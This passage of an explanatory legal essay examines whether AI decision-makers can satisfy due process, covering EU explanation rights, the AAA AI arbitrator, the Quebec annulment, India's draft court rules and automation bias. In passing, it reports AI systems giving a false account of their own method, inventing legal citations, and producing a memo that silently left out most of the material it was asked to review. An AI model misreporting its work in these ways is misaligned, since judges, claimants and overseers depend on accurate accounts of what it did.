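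The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to get the result. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. It might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. In the home-care example, that would mean telling the man he would get four more hours if he lived alone.

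Because of the word "actually", an LLM's fluent explanation would seem to fall short if the company cannot connect it to the real decision. On trade secrets, the ruling is closer to Winmill's approach than to Wisconsin's. A company that claims secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests in each case. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

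Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk systems, including many of those used in public benefits, employment and law enforcement. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must clearly and meaningfully explain its role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a human made the decision on the basis of the system's output. But it does not expressly require an explanation of how the system reached that output, so an agency that doesn't know this might still comply.

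Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for these high-risk systems until as late as December 2, 2027. The proposal would delay the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but it did not list Article 86 among the provisions to be delayed. If those rules were delayed, someone who asked for an explanation before the new date could face the argument that no system yet counted as high-risk.

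## A hearing before an impartial decision-maker

Notice is of little use unless someone considers the reply. If the man whose home care fell to 23 hours a week can prove that his nephew has moved out, he needs a decision-maker who will consider the proof, can change his hours because of it, and gains nothing by refusing.

### "The one who decides must hear"

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, set maximum fees for the firms that bought and sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner had collected the evidence, and another official had heard the lawyers' arguments. The firms alleged that Wallace signed the order without reading or hearing any of the evidence or arguments, and knew only what his staff had told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court ruled that, if this was true, the firms had not received the "full hearing" that the law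 required, because "the one who decides must hear." The Court allowed Wallace's staff to sort and analyze the evidence, but required him to consider it himself.

The dispute returned to the Court several times. In 1938 the justices struck down the order because officials who had argued the government's side had also drafted the findings and discussed them with Wallace in private. The firms had no chance to answer those findings before he adopted them. In 1941 the Court added that the trial judge should not have let the firms' lawyers question Wallace about how he reached his decision, just as they could not have questioned a judge about his.

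The law requires officials to consider the evidence but rarely lets anyone check whether they did. An AI system that decides a case must also consider the evidence, but an agency can rerun the case as often as it likes to see whether the evidence made a difference. If an official signs a decision the system drafted, *Morgan* requires the official to weigh the evidence, though the official may use a summary.

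### Testing whether a machine can hear

The European Court of Human Rights similarly requires a tribunal to hear the parties, which means properly examining their arguments and evidence (Górski, 2023, *Why a Human Court?*). To meet this rule, a machine would have to receive what a person submits, be able to change its answer because of it, and respond to the person's points. An agency can test all three, though not equally well.

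An AI decision-maker can fail to receive all the evidence without anyone noticing. Software may cut off a long file, misread a scanned page or pass on only a summary. In the war-crimes experiment, GPT-4o received only summaries of the longest documents. To detect such failures, an agency can log exactly what the model received. It can also put a distinctive fact on different pages of a test file and ask the model to find it.

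The agency can test whether evidence changes the system's answer by using cases in which it should. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agency takes 100 refused claims and adds to each a document that should reverse the refusal. The system changes its answer in 90 of them, so 10 people who had proved their case would still lose. The agency then replaces each document with an irrelevant one of the same length, and the system still changes its answer in 12 cases. Those 12 changes must come from instability or from sensitivity to things that shouldn't matter. The content of the evidence therefore raised the reversal rate by 78 percentage points.

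The test works only when the right answer is clear, so it is less informative about close calls. It should also include documents that a careful official would reject. The models that Molfetta and colleagues tested were open to persuasion, but they often followed an altered law as readily as a real one.

To check whether a decision responds to the claimant, someone can list the claimant's arguments and see whether the decision answers each one. Human courts sometimes fail this test. In *Cupiał v. Poland*, the European court found that the Polish courts had made no effort to analyze one of the applicant's complaints. An LLM can write a sentence about every argument, but that does not show that any argument affected the result. According to Górski, European case law treats considering an argument and giving reasons as separate duties. To find out whether an argument affected the result, an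 agency would have to rerun the case without it, as with the nephew in the home-care example.

Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point to another part of a proper hearing, the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, a judge must still decide, and the side that had to prove the point loses. An AI system that chose the more plausible story would not apply this rule. Linna and Linna propose turning such legal requirements into obligations that developers can test. To test the burden of proof, a tester could remove all the evidence on an essential point and check that the side that had to prove it loses. Robodebt would have failed this test because it made people disprove debts that the government had not established.

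*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports experiments in which people thought proceedings before a human judge were fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that was easier to interpret. People's doubts seemed to be more about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than about whether it had understood the person's point of view. If so, some of the preference for human judges depends on how well machines perform, and may weaken as they improve.

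### Whether only a person can judge

Some objections to AI judges would still apply however much the technology improved. Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that a machine would not be making valid legal decisions even if nobody could tell its rulings apart from a human judge's.

The 2024 article describes two imaginary creatures that can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. The Martian does it by tracking every particle in the universe, and the syntax monster by knowing every statistical pattern in written texts. Both announce that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can only describe the particles that would have led the court's printer to produce those words, and the monster can only describe which patterns of letters tend to follow which others. Neither gives Tom a reason why he ought to pay. A human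 judge who said that the ruling resulted from a missed lunch would also fail to give one, and Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and leave.

The thought experiment defines the monster as something that only predicts. Whether an LLM also only predicts is partly a question of fact. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its network calculated the sum, although it gave a false account of its method. A system trained to predict text can therefore do more than memorize which words go together. Afrouzi would reply that a calculation still isn't a reason, since the argument is meant to cover every system that works by correlation.

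But the difference between a reason and a correlation has some testable consequences. Suppose the machine stops ordering payment when the proof that Tom promised the money is removed, but still orders it when only the names and wording change. The promise then affects the machine's decision much as it should affect a judge's. The machine may still not accept the promise as a reason in the way a person can. But due process has never required proof that officials accept reasons in this way, and since the 1941 *Morgan* ruling lawyers have seldom been able to ask about it. The argument is better as an account of ideal judging than as a reading of the Due Process Clauses.

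A broader objection is that AI is structurally incompatible with the judge's role. On this view, a text is a judicial opinion because of how the judge arrived at it, so a machine that produces a perfect imitation has not judged the case. A judge questions witnesses and notices how they answer, considers the facts and the law in light of each other, exercises discretion, and understands the reasons for the result.

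Seeing witnesses in person matters less for due process than it may seem. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court accepted that officials could settle most disability claims from medical reports. People are also not especially good at judging honesty by watching someone. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 studies in 2006 and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a hearing lets the claimant find out what is troubling the decision-maker and answer it on the spot, an advantage the Court recognized in *Goldberg*. An LLM could question the claimant too, but a system that only receives a file and returns a decision gives the claimant no chance to respond.

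Discretion is a more serious difficulty. Górski gives the example of free-speech cases in which a judge must decide whether criticism went beyond generally accepted limits of exaggeration. The answer depends on what the public tolerates now, which may differ from what it tolerated when the law was written. Górski feared that an AI judge might apply the law correctly on paper but miss what people consider fair. Katz and Zamir found that models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, which supports this fear. But Górski's belief that AI depends on predetermined definitions and datasets fits the tools of 2023 better than current LLMs, which can read evidence that nobody anticipated.

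In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison lives under the same criminal law and could, in principle, stand trial under it. A machine cannot go to prison or lose home care, so the argument applies no matter how well AI makes decisions.

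Human judges meet this standard unevenly. An immigration judge is very unlikely ever to need asylum, and few judges will apply for Medicaid. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want the person judging a particular defendant to be able to think "that could be me." Legislators who authorize a machine judge arguably make themselves subject to it, but they would be thinking about people in general. A human judge's ability to imagine being the defendant is a good reason to prefer one even to a more accurate machine. It does not guarantee sympathy, since the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment were harsher on the defendant they had reason to dislike.

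### Judging the judge by its work

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, would judge an AI by the opinions it writes, regardless of how it works. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposed opinion-writing contests between AI programs and human judges. If a program regularly won, and its owners could protect it from hacking, he thought we should in principle accept it as a judge. His standard is persuasion because lawyers often disagree about which answer is correct, and we already choose and assess human judges largely by whether their reasoning convinces us.

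When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's LLMs gave conflicting answers to the same appeal, a legal expert found no unsound analysis in either version. A program that can write a convincing opinion for either side could win Volokh's contest whichever side it chose, so winning would not show that it had chosen well. Human judges can also produce convincing opinions on both sides of a case, as any good dissent demonstrates. But a person usually cannot write the opposite opinion on a second request, so a judge's opinion is some evidence of what the judge thinks. A fairer contest would give each entrant the same case many times, with small changes, and score the whole set.

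Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, also compares machines with the judges we have. Winter argues that AI "does not have to be perfect, but only better" to earn an important role in the courts, and relies on the bail study that predicted large cuts in pretrial jailing. Its designers trained their algorithm on data about 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In simulations, the algorithm could also reduce crime without jailing more people, while reducing racial disparities. Winter accepts that an algorithm can carry past discrimination forward through facts such as a zip code, but regards this as a problem designers can solve.

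That confidence has some support for bail, because later events can test the predictions. Nobody can check in the same way whether Tom's promise was binding or whether a claimant's pain was severe enough. The algorithm also estimates risk from records without hearing from anyone, so a defendant with a good explanation for a missed court date has no way to give it.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether due process requires a human decision-maker. Its *Morgan* and *Goldberg* opinions assume one because nobody had proposed anything else. A court could allow an AI judge on the ground that the opinions require certain functions and a machine now performs them, or forbid one on the ground that a "hearing" has always meant a hearing by a person. The arguments about reasons and role reversal are likely to matter most in that choice, since neither the text of the Constitution nor an error rate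 will settle it.

### Independence from whoever controls the machine

Winter is much less confident about judicial independence, and writes that it "remains unclear" how to protect it if AI takes over most judging. A machine has no salary, relatives or political ambitions, so it could not have a personal stake in a case, as the mayor of North College Hill did when he earned $12 from each conviction. But the people who build, instruct and pay for the machine may have a stake in its decisions, and the usual protections do not cover them.

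The table sets out the main human safeguards next to measures that might serve the same purpose for AI.

| Threat | Safeguard for human judges | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the result | Disqualification | A contract that pays the vendor the same whatever the system decides |
| Ties to one side | Disclosure and recusal | Disclosure of the vendor's interests, and another decision-maker when the vendor has a stake in the case |
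| Pressure from the government | Life tenure and protected pay for federal judges | A fixed version that the agency cannot change alone, with a public record of changes |
| Private contact with one side | A ban on private communications about the case | Publication of the standing instructions |
| Prejudice or misconduct | Appeal and discipline | Tests on matched cases, and withdrawal of a system that fails |

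Most LLM products receive standing instructions before each case, in a hidden text that sets out their task. An agency under pressure to save money could add a line such as "where the evidence is evenly balanced, choose the lower figure." Each decision would still look reasonable, and no claimant would know about the line. Wallace's private talks with the officials who had argued the case had a similar effect, because they let one side influence the decision without giving the other a chance to respond.

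The nearest precedent may be *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). The head of a coal company spent about $3 million to help elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court when the company had a large case heading there. The judge refused to step aside and voted for the company. The US Supreme Court held that due process required him to withdraw, without finding that he was actually biased. An agency that buys an AI system, writes its instructions and can replace it at any time has more control over the system than the coal executive had over the judge.

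The comparison has limits, because *Withrow* allows an agency to investigate and judge the same case, and an agency's human examiners depend on it for their jobs. But each examiner has a conscience and a reputation. An agency that wants harsher decisions has to persuade or replace examiners one at a time, and they may resist, as Michigan's contractor found. When the Trump administration replaced much of the immigration bench, researchers could see it happening. Someone who controlled a single AI judge could change the outcome of every case by changing one paragraph of its instructions, perhaps without anyone outside noticing.

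Górski thinks this concern is no greater for machines than for people. Górski takes independence to mean freedom from outside interference, not from all influence, since education, culture and legal databases shape human judges as much as data shapes a model. Górski also argues that technical safeguards could protect an algorithm while it decides, and that experts can inspect the data behind an AI judgment but not a judge's mind.

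That is right in principle, but it assumes that somebody discloses the data. The companies behind the leading commercial LLMs do not publish all their training data or all their choices about which answers to reward. Such choices can have unintended legal effects. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave almost opposite advice about breaking a contract, though neither company probably set out to adopt a theory of contract law. Human judges hold such theories too, but a legal system with many judges contains many theories, and lawyers can learn a judge's theory by reading the judge's past opinions.

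According to the University of Chicago Law School, Eric Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that human judges work within a complicated institution, where different levels of courts respond to one another and to political and social pressure. He thought this would be hard to reproduce with AI. A vendor's update process is not a substitute for that system.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

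The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has already built a system that drafts decisions in real disputes. The AAA is a nonprofit that runs arbitrations, in which the parties agree to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute instead of a court. On November 3, 2025, it opened an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses (AAA-ICDR, 2025). It developed the system with QuantumBlack, the consulting firm McKinsey's AI business, according to Zetlin & De Chiara's *AI-Powered Construction Arbitration Launched by the American Arbitration Association* (2025).

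The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since February 18, set out most of the process. The association's web page, *AI Arbitrator*, describes what happens between the AI and the human arbitrator.

1. The claimant describes the dispute online and pays $2,500, which the association refunds only if the other side declines the process.
2. The respondent has 10 business days to agree. If it refuses, but the contract calls for AAA arbitration, the case moves to the association's ordinary procedure.
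3. The two sides take turns to submit arguments and evidence, normally with 10 business days for each turn. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else.
4. The AI summarizes the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties can comment on the summaries.
5. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's national list. The arbitrator must disclose any conflict of interest, and a party can object on grounds such as bias.
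6. The AI analyzes the key issues, and the human arbitrator can give it feedback. It then drafts an award with brief reasons.
7. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.
8. Either side then has 10 business days to ask for the correction of a clerical or calculation error, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision itself.

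Step 4 improves on ordinary practice. Parties to a normal case rarely learn that the arbitrator has misunderstood an argument until they receive the award, when it is too late. Here they can point out the misunderstanding before the award, which directly addresses one way an AI can fail to give parties a hearing.

The later steps are less open. The parties see neither the AI's analysis of the key issues nor its draft award, so they cannot correct a mistake that first appears there. This resembles the private findings in the 1938 *Morgan* ruling, with the important difference that the AI did not argue for one side. The AI also selects the arbitrator who will check its work. The rules do not specify how it chooses, so the parties cannot tell whether it favors arbitrators who seldom change its drafts.

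Whether the human arbitrator decides the case depends on how they use those last few days. The rules appoint the arbitrator to "hear and decide the case," but they also have the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision." According to the web page, the tool does not make case decisions on its own. Both descriptions could be accurate if the arbitrator reads the parties' submissions and then tests the draft against them. An arbitrator who reads only the summaries and the draft would be in roughly the position that the stockyard firms said Wallace was in. The parties could not easily find out what the arbitrator had read, because the rules bar them from calling the arbitrator as a witness in court.

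The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on its past construction awards and had experts refine it, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The association's awards are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they tend to favor, say, contractors over property owners.

Little evidence yet shows how well the arrangement works. By March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not produced any awards, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The association advertises decisions 20% to 25% faster and savings of at least 35%, but it was already reporting those figures from early testing in October 2025, before the AI arbitrator accepted any cases.

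### Why consent changes the question

Due process limits what a government may impose on people. Two companies that choose arbitration give up a court hearing voluntarily, and the Due Process Clauses do not stop them from choosing a cheap and simple procedure. A US court asked to set aside the award applies the Federal Arbitration Act, which allows it to do so for problems such as corruption, obvious partiality, a refusal to hear important evidence, and arbitrators who exceed their powers. An ordinary mistake about the law is usually not enough. So the main question about AI in arbitration is whether the parties got the procedure they agreed to.

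In a Quebec case from April 2026, a court annulled an arbitration award because of its AI-generated reasoning. ARIHQ, an association of care homes, had lost the arbitration against the public health agency Santé Québec. An AI tool had invented every legal authority in the arbitrator's analysis. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the case as the first publicly reported annulment of this kind.

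The Quebec Superior Court rejected ARIHQ's argument that the award was wrong in law. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the court held that a legal error was no reason to annul an award, and added that the 90-day notice period in dispute was valid anyway. The court annulled the award because the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power," as quoted in *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026). The parties had chosen a human arbitrator, and he had not made the whole decision himself. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, as Arbitration Matters' *Québec* points out. Presumably it would have viewed the case differently if both sides had agreed to an AI draft.

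The invented authorities made the delegation obvious. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone would detect it if the AI had made no such mistakes. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, LaPaglia claimed that the arbitrator who ruled against him in a dispute with the video game company had used AI. He pointed to facts in the award that nobody had presented at the hearing, but he also relied on ChatGPT's output that the text was likely AI-generated. A California federal court dismissed the case on procedural grounds without deciding whether the claim was true, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025).

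Consent is most convincing between construction companies with lawyers. The AAA expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Parties can agree to use the tool in advance, so a phone company or employer might add a clause to its standard contract that many people would accept without reading. Consent would be weaker still in a public benefits program. Someone who needs Medicaid cannot get it elsewhere, so an agency that required applicants to accept an AI judge would give them little choice.

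### What courts reserve for human judges

India's Supreme Court has drafted some of the most detailed rules on the use of AI in courts. Indian judges face strong pressure to use it. In March 2026 India had more than 50 million pending cases, which would take over 300 years to clear at the current pace, according to the Blavatnik School of Government (2026). Some people will die before their cases are heard, which makes a right to a human hearing worth much less to them.

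The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), published for comment on June 3, would nevertheless reserve judging for people. It would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority," and only judicial officers could determine questions of law, fact and justice. Regulation 20 would prohibit any judicial outcome that rests solely on an algorithm or AI-generated information, and would forbid using AI for sentencing or for deciding whether a witness is credible, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). The rules were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026).

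The draft requires a human to be present and, under regulation 8, makes an officer who uses AI solely responsible for the decision. The officer may not excuse a plainly wrong decision by blaming a hallucination or a system nobody can understand, and must take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it. But the same regulation lets the officer skip verification for reasons recorded in writing. The general principles do not limit those reasons, so a judge with hundreds of cases waiting may find one to skip verification.

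The draft regulations would restrict courts' use of black-box systems, which nobody can explain, but their general principle on the subject is not a complete ban. Regulation 7 requires "heightened scrutiny" and restrictions for such systems in high-risk uses. *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026*, by the industry body DSCI, describes a stricter rule, under which courts could not use black-box systems for document review where liberty or legal rights may be affected. The draft also defines an explainable system as one that can give a comprehensible account of how it arrived at its output. An LLM will produce something that reads like such an account for any decision, so a court would still have to find out whether it described how the LLM actually reached the decision.

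The High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat has gone further. Its policy bars AI from any form of decision-making, legal reasoning or drafting of substantive orders, and from bail and sentencing, according to LiveLaw's *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*. One reason given in the policy's text, which TaxGuru reproduces, is the risk of "gradual over-reliance on AI, less use of human mind." This ban is simpler than the national draft because a judge doesn't have to work out when assistance has become a decision. It also prevents judges from using AI as a second opinion that might catch their mistakes.

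European law is closer to India's national draft. The introduction to the EU's AI Act says that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity." That passage guides how courts interpret the Act but does not create a separate right.

All of these rules concern courts, tribunals or people who act like judges. India's draft covers tribunals and commissions that decide disputes, but it would not normally cover a welfare office's first decision to stop a payment. MiDAS made its fraud findings at that first stage, and few of the people it accused appealed. Guaranteeing a human judge would not have helped those who didn't appeal unless the guarantee also applied to the agency's first decision.

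## Human review and appeal

Many laws that let a computer help decide a person's case also require a human to check the result, before the decision takes effect or when someone complains. How useful that check is depends on what the reviewer sees, because even a careful official who reads only the machine's summary cannot find a fact it left out.

### Three designs

In the first design, an official approves every decision before it takes effect. In the second, the decision takes effect automatically, and an official reviews it if the person asks. In the third, a new decision-maker rehears the whole case, accepts new evidence and does not have to defer to the original decision.

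| Design | What the reviewer usually sees | AI errors it can reveal | AI errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | The machine's output and reasons, and the file if there is time to read it | Absurd results, and invented citations if someone looks them up | Missing facts and plausible mistakes |
| Review on request | The file the machine used, and the person's complaint | Wrong facts that the person knows about | Errors the person cannot recognize, and errors in the shared data |
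| Full new hearing | All the evidence, including anything new, and usually the person | Missing facts, misread documents and unusual circumstances | Errors in cases that nobody appeals, and faulty rules that the new decision-maker must also apply |

A review corrects an error only if the case reaches a reviewer, the reviewer notices the error, and the reviewer can change the result. The share of errors corrected is therefore

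$$c = p_{\text{reach}} \times p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{correct}}$$

This is the same $c$ as in the residual-error formula. The figures in the following example are invented, except for the 7% appeal rate, which is Michigan's. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, and reviewers can correct every error they notice. An official who must approve every decision but notices only 30% of the errors will correct 30. A full hearing might expose 85% of the errors that reach it, but if only 7% of people appeal, hearings will correct about six. A weak check on every decision can therefore correct more errors than a thorough one that few people use. Together, the two checks would correct about 34. If clearer notices led 40% of people to appeal, the total would rise to about 54.

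### Approving every decision

An official who approves every decision may hardly look at some of them. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. Cigna is a private company, but a benefits agency could set up the same procedure.

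Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can affect reviewers even when they have plenty of time. People may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow advice that is wrong. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) demonstrated the first kind of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using a flight simulator experiment with 80 students. When an automated aid failed to mention certain events, students who had the aid responded correctly to only 59% of them, compared with 97% for students who had the same instruments but no aid.

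The most relevant recent experiment on the second form is in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six cases with advice from ChatGPT. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73%, while the other group scored 85%. Because both groups had advice, the experiment does not show how well the physicians would have done alone. An older review of clinical software by Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely than no advice.

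Experience helps reviewers resist an AI's mistakes, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI's suggestion. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

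Reviewers can also do badly because the task is hard. The Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process* describes face recognition research by David White and colleagues (2015), in which people tried to find a match among candidates a computer had picked. They made errors 50% of the time, even with high-quality passport photos. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist examiners with much more training did 20 percentage points better, so an agency that wants useful reviewers may have to train them for the task instead of relying on general experience.

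Government officials do not seem to trust algorithms more than they trust human experts. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because an official who trusts an algorithm as much as a colleague will look for the mistakes a colleague would make, and the algorithm may make different ones.

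Human review of human work can also be weak. David Ames and colleagues (2020), in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, studied the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where staff checked a random sample of draft decisions before the board issued them. The checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the board. Requiring a person to approve an AI's decisions may therefore change very little, but that is not a reason to prefer human decision-makers in every case.

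### Whether advice improves officials' decisions

An official and a machine working together may do worse than the more accurate of the two would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together tended to improve on people's results when they were more accurate than the AI, but to worsen the AI's results when it was more accurate.

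Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges often override them. Their evidence includes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a pretrial risk score in randomly selected cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial and found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. The trial involved one judge and a simple score, so it is weak evidence of how judges would use a modern LLM.

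Judges may have good reasons to override a risk score, because they can see things it does not include, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo, two examples given by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. But judges also react to tiredness and to a defendant's manner, which may have little to do with risk. An override improves a decision only if the extra information outweighs these distractions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. Giving every judge the last word therefore protects some defendants and harms others, depending on the judge.

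### Fabricated material in court orders

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders because of errors that they later attributed to AI. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case attributed invented quotations to the defendants. According to Ho and Martin, it also said that courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

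Both judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against chambers policy, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both drafts went out because people skipped the usual checks, not because a reviewer read the invented passages and believed them. Lawyers in the two cases soon spotted the mistakes because they knew what their clients had argued and could read the statute. Someone without a lawyer who received a letter about food stamps with similar mistakes might not have noticed them.

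In a Georgia divorce case, invented citations went uncorrected until the appeal. The trial judge had refused to reopen the divorce in an order that cited two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order. Judges often sign orders written by the winning side, and did so long before AI. When the wife appealed and pointed out the problem, the lawyer filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, on June 30, 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that someone had used AI but did not establish it.

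Ho and Martin give an example of an omission, which is much harder to catch than an invented citation. They asked Claude Fable 5 to analyze the objections in 88,800 public comments on a change to federal environmental rules. In 18 minutes it produced a structured memo with references that looked accurate. They had to inspect the steps it had taken to discover that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search. If an environmental group had raised a unique objection that the searches missed, a judge reading the memo would not have known it was missing.

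Judges use AI mostly for this kind of work. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in four types of court in December 2025, and 112 replied. The results include:

| Question | Share of judges who answered |
|---|---|
| Have used an AI tool in their judicial work | 61.6% |
| Use one weekly or daily | 22.4% |
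| Use AI for legal research | 30.0% |
| Use AI to review documents | 15.5% |
| Formally prohibit AI in chambers | 20.4% |
| Discourage it without prohibiting it | 17.6% |
| Have no official policy | 24.1% |
| Had no AI training from court administrators | 45.5% |

The margin of error on the first figure is about nine percentage points. The low response rate adds uncertainty, because judges who use AI may have been more likely to respond, or less willing to admit using it. Only six appeals judges replied. The judges used specialized legal products more often than general ones such as ChatGPT, perhaps because they trust familiar suppliers, although those products also produce fake legal citations.

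In February 2026 an appeals court commented on an interview with Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey. He had described using AI as an adjunct in an election-law case. The court could not tell whether he meant the case it was reviewing, but it warned that the public must not think judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools," according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*. The court did not explain how to tell when assistance becomes outsourcing.

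### Europe's rule against solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as stopping a welfare payment. These decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, the organization must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 therefore requires a human in every such decision by default, and relies on review when an exception applies.

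An organization could try to escape the rule by having someone click "approve" on every result. European data protection authorities advised against this in 2017, saying that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review," and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, though the European Commission has since tried to change that, according to Rijo. Since February 5, 2026, Britain has generally allowed significant automated decisions as long as there are safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

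The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 dealt with another way around the rule, splitting the decision between two organizations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the decision to her, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision.

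The same reasoning would help in public benefits cases if an agency's staff nearly always adopt a model's recommendation. To prove this, an outsider would need records of how often staff depart from the recommendation. Even then, a low rate of disagreement might mean the model is very accurate.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22. Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers rated them too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The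 authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed.

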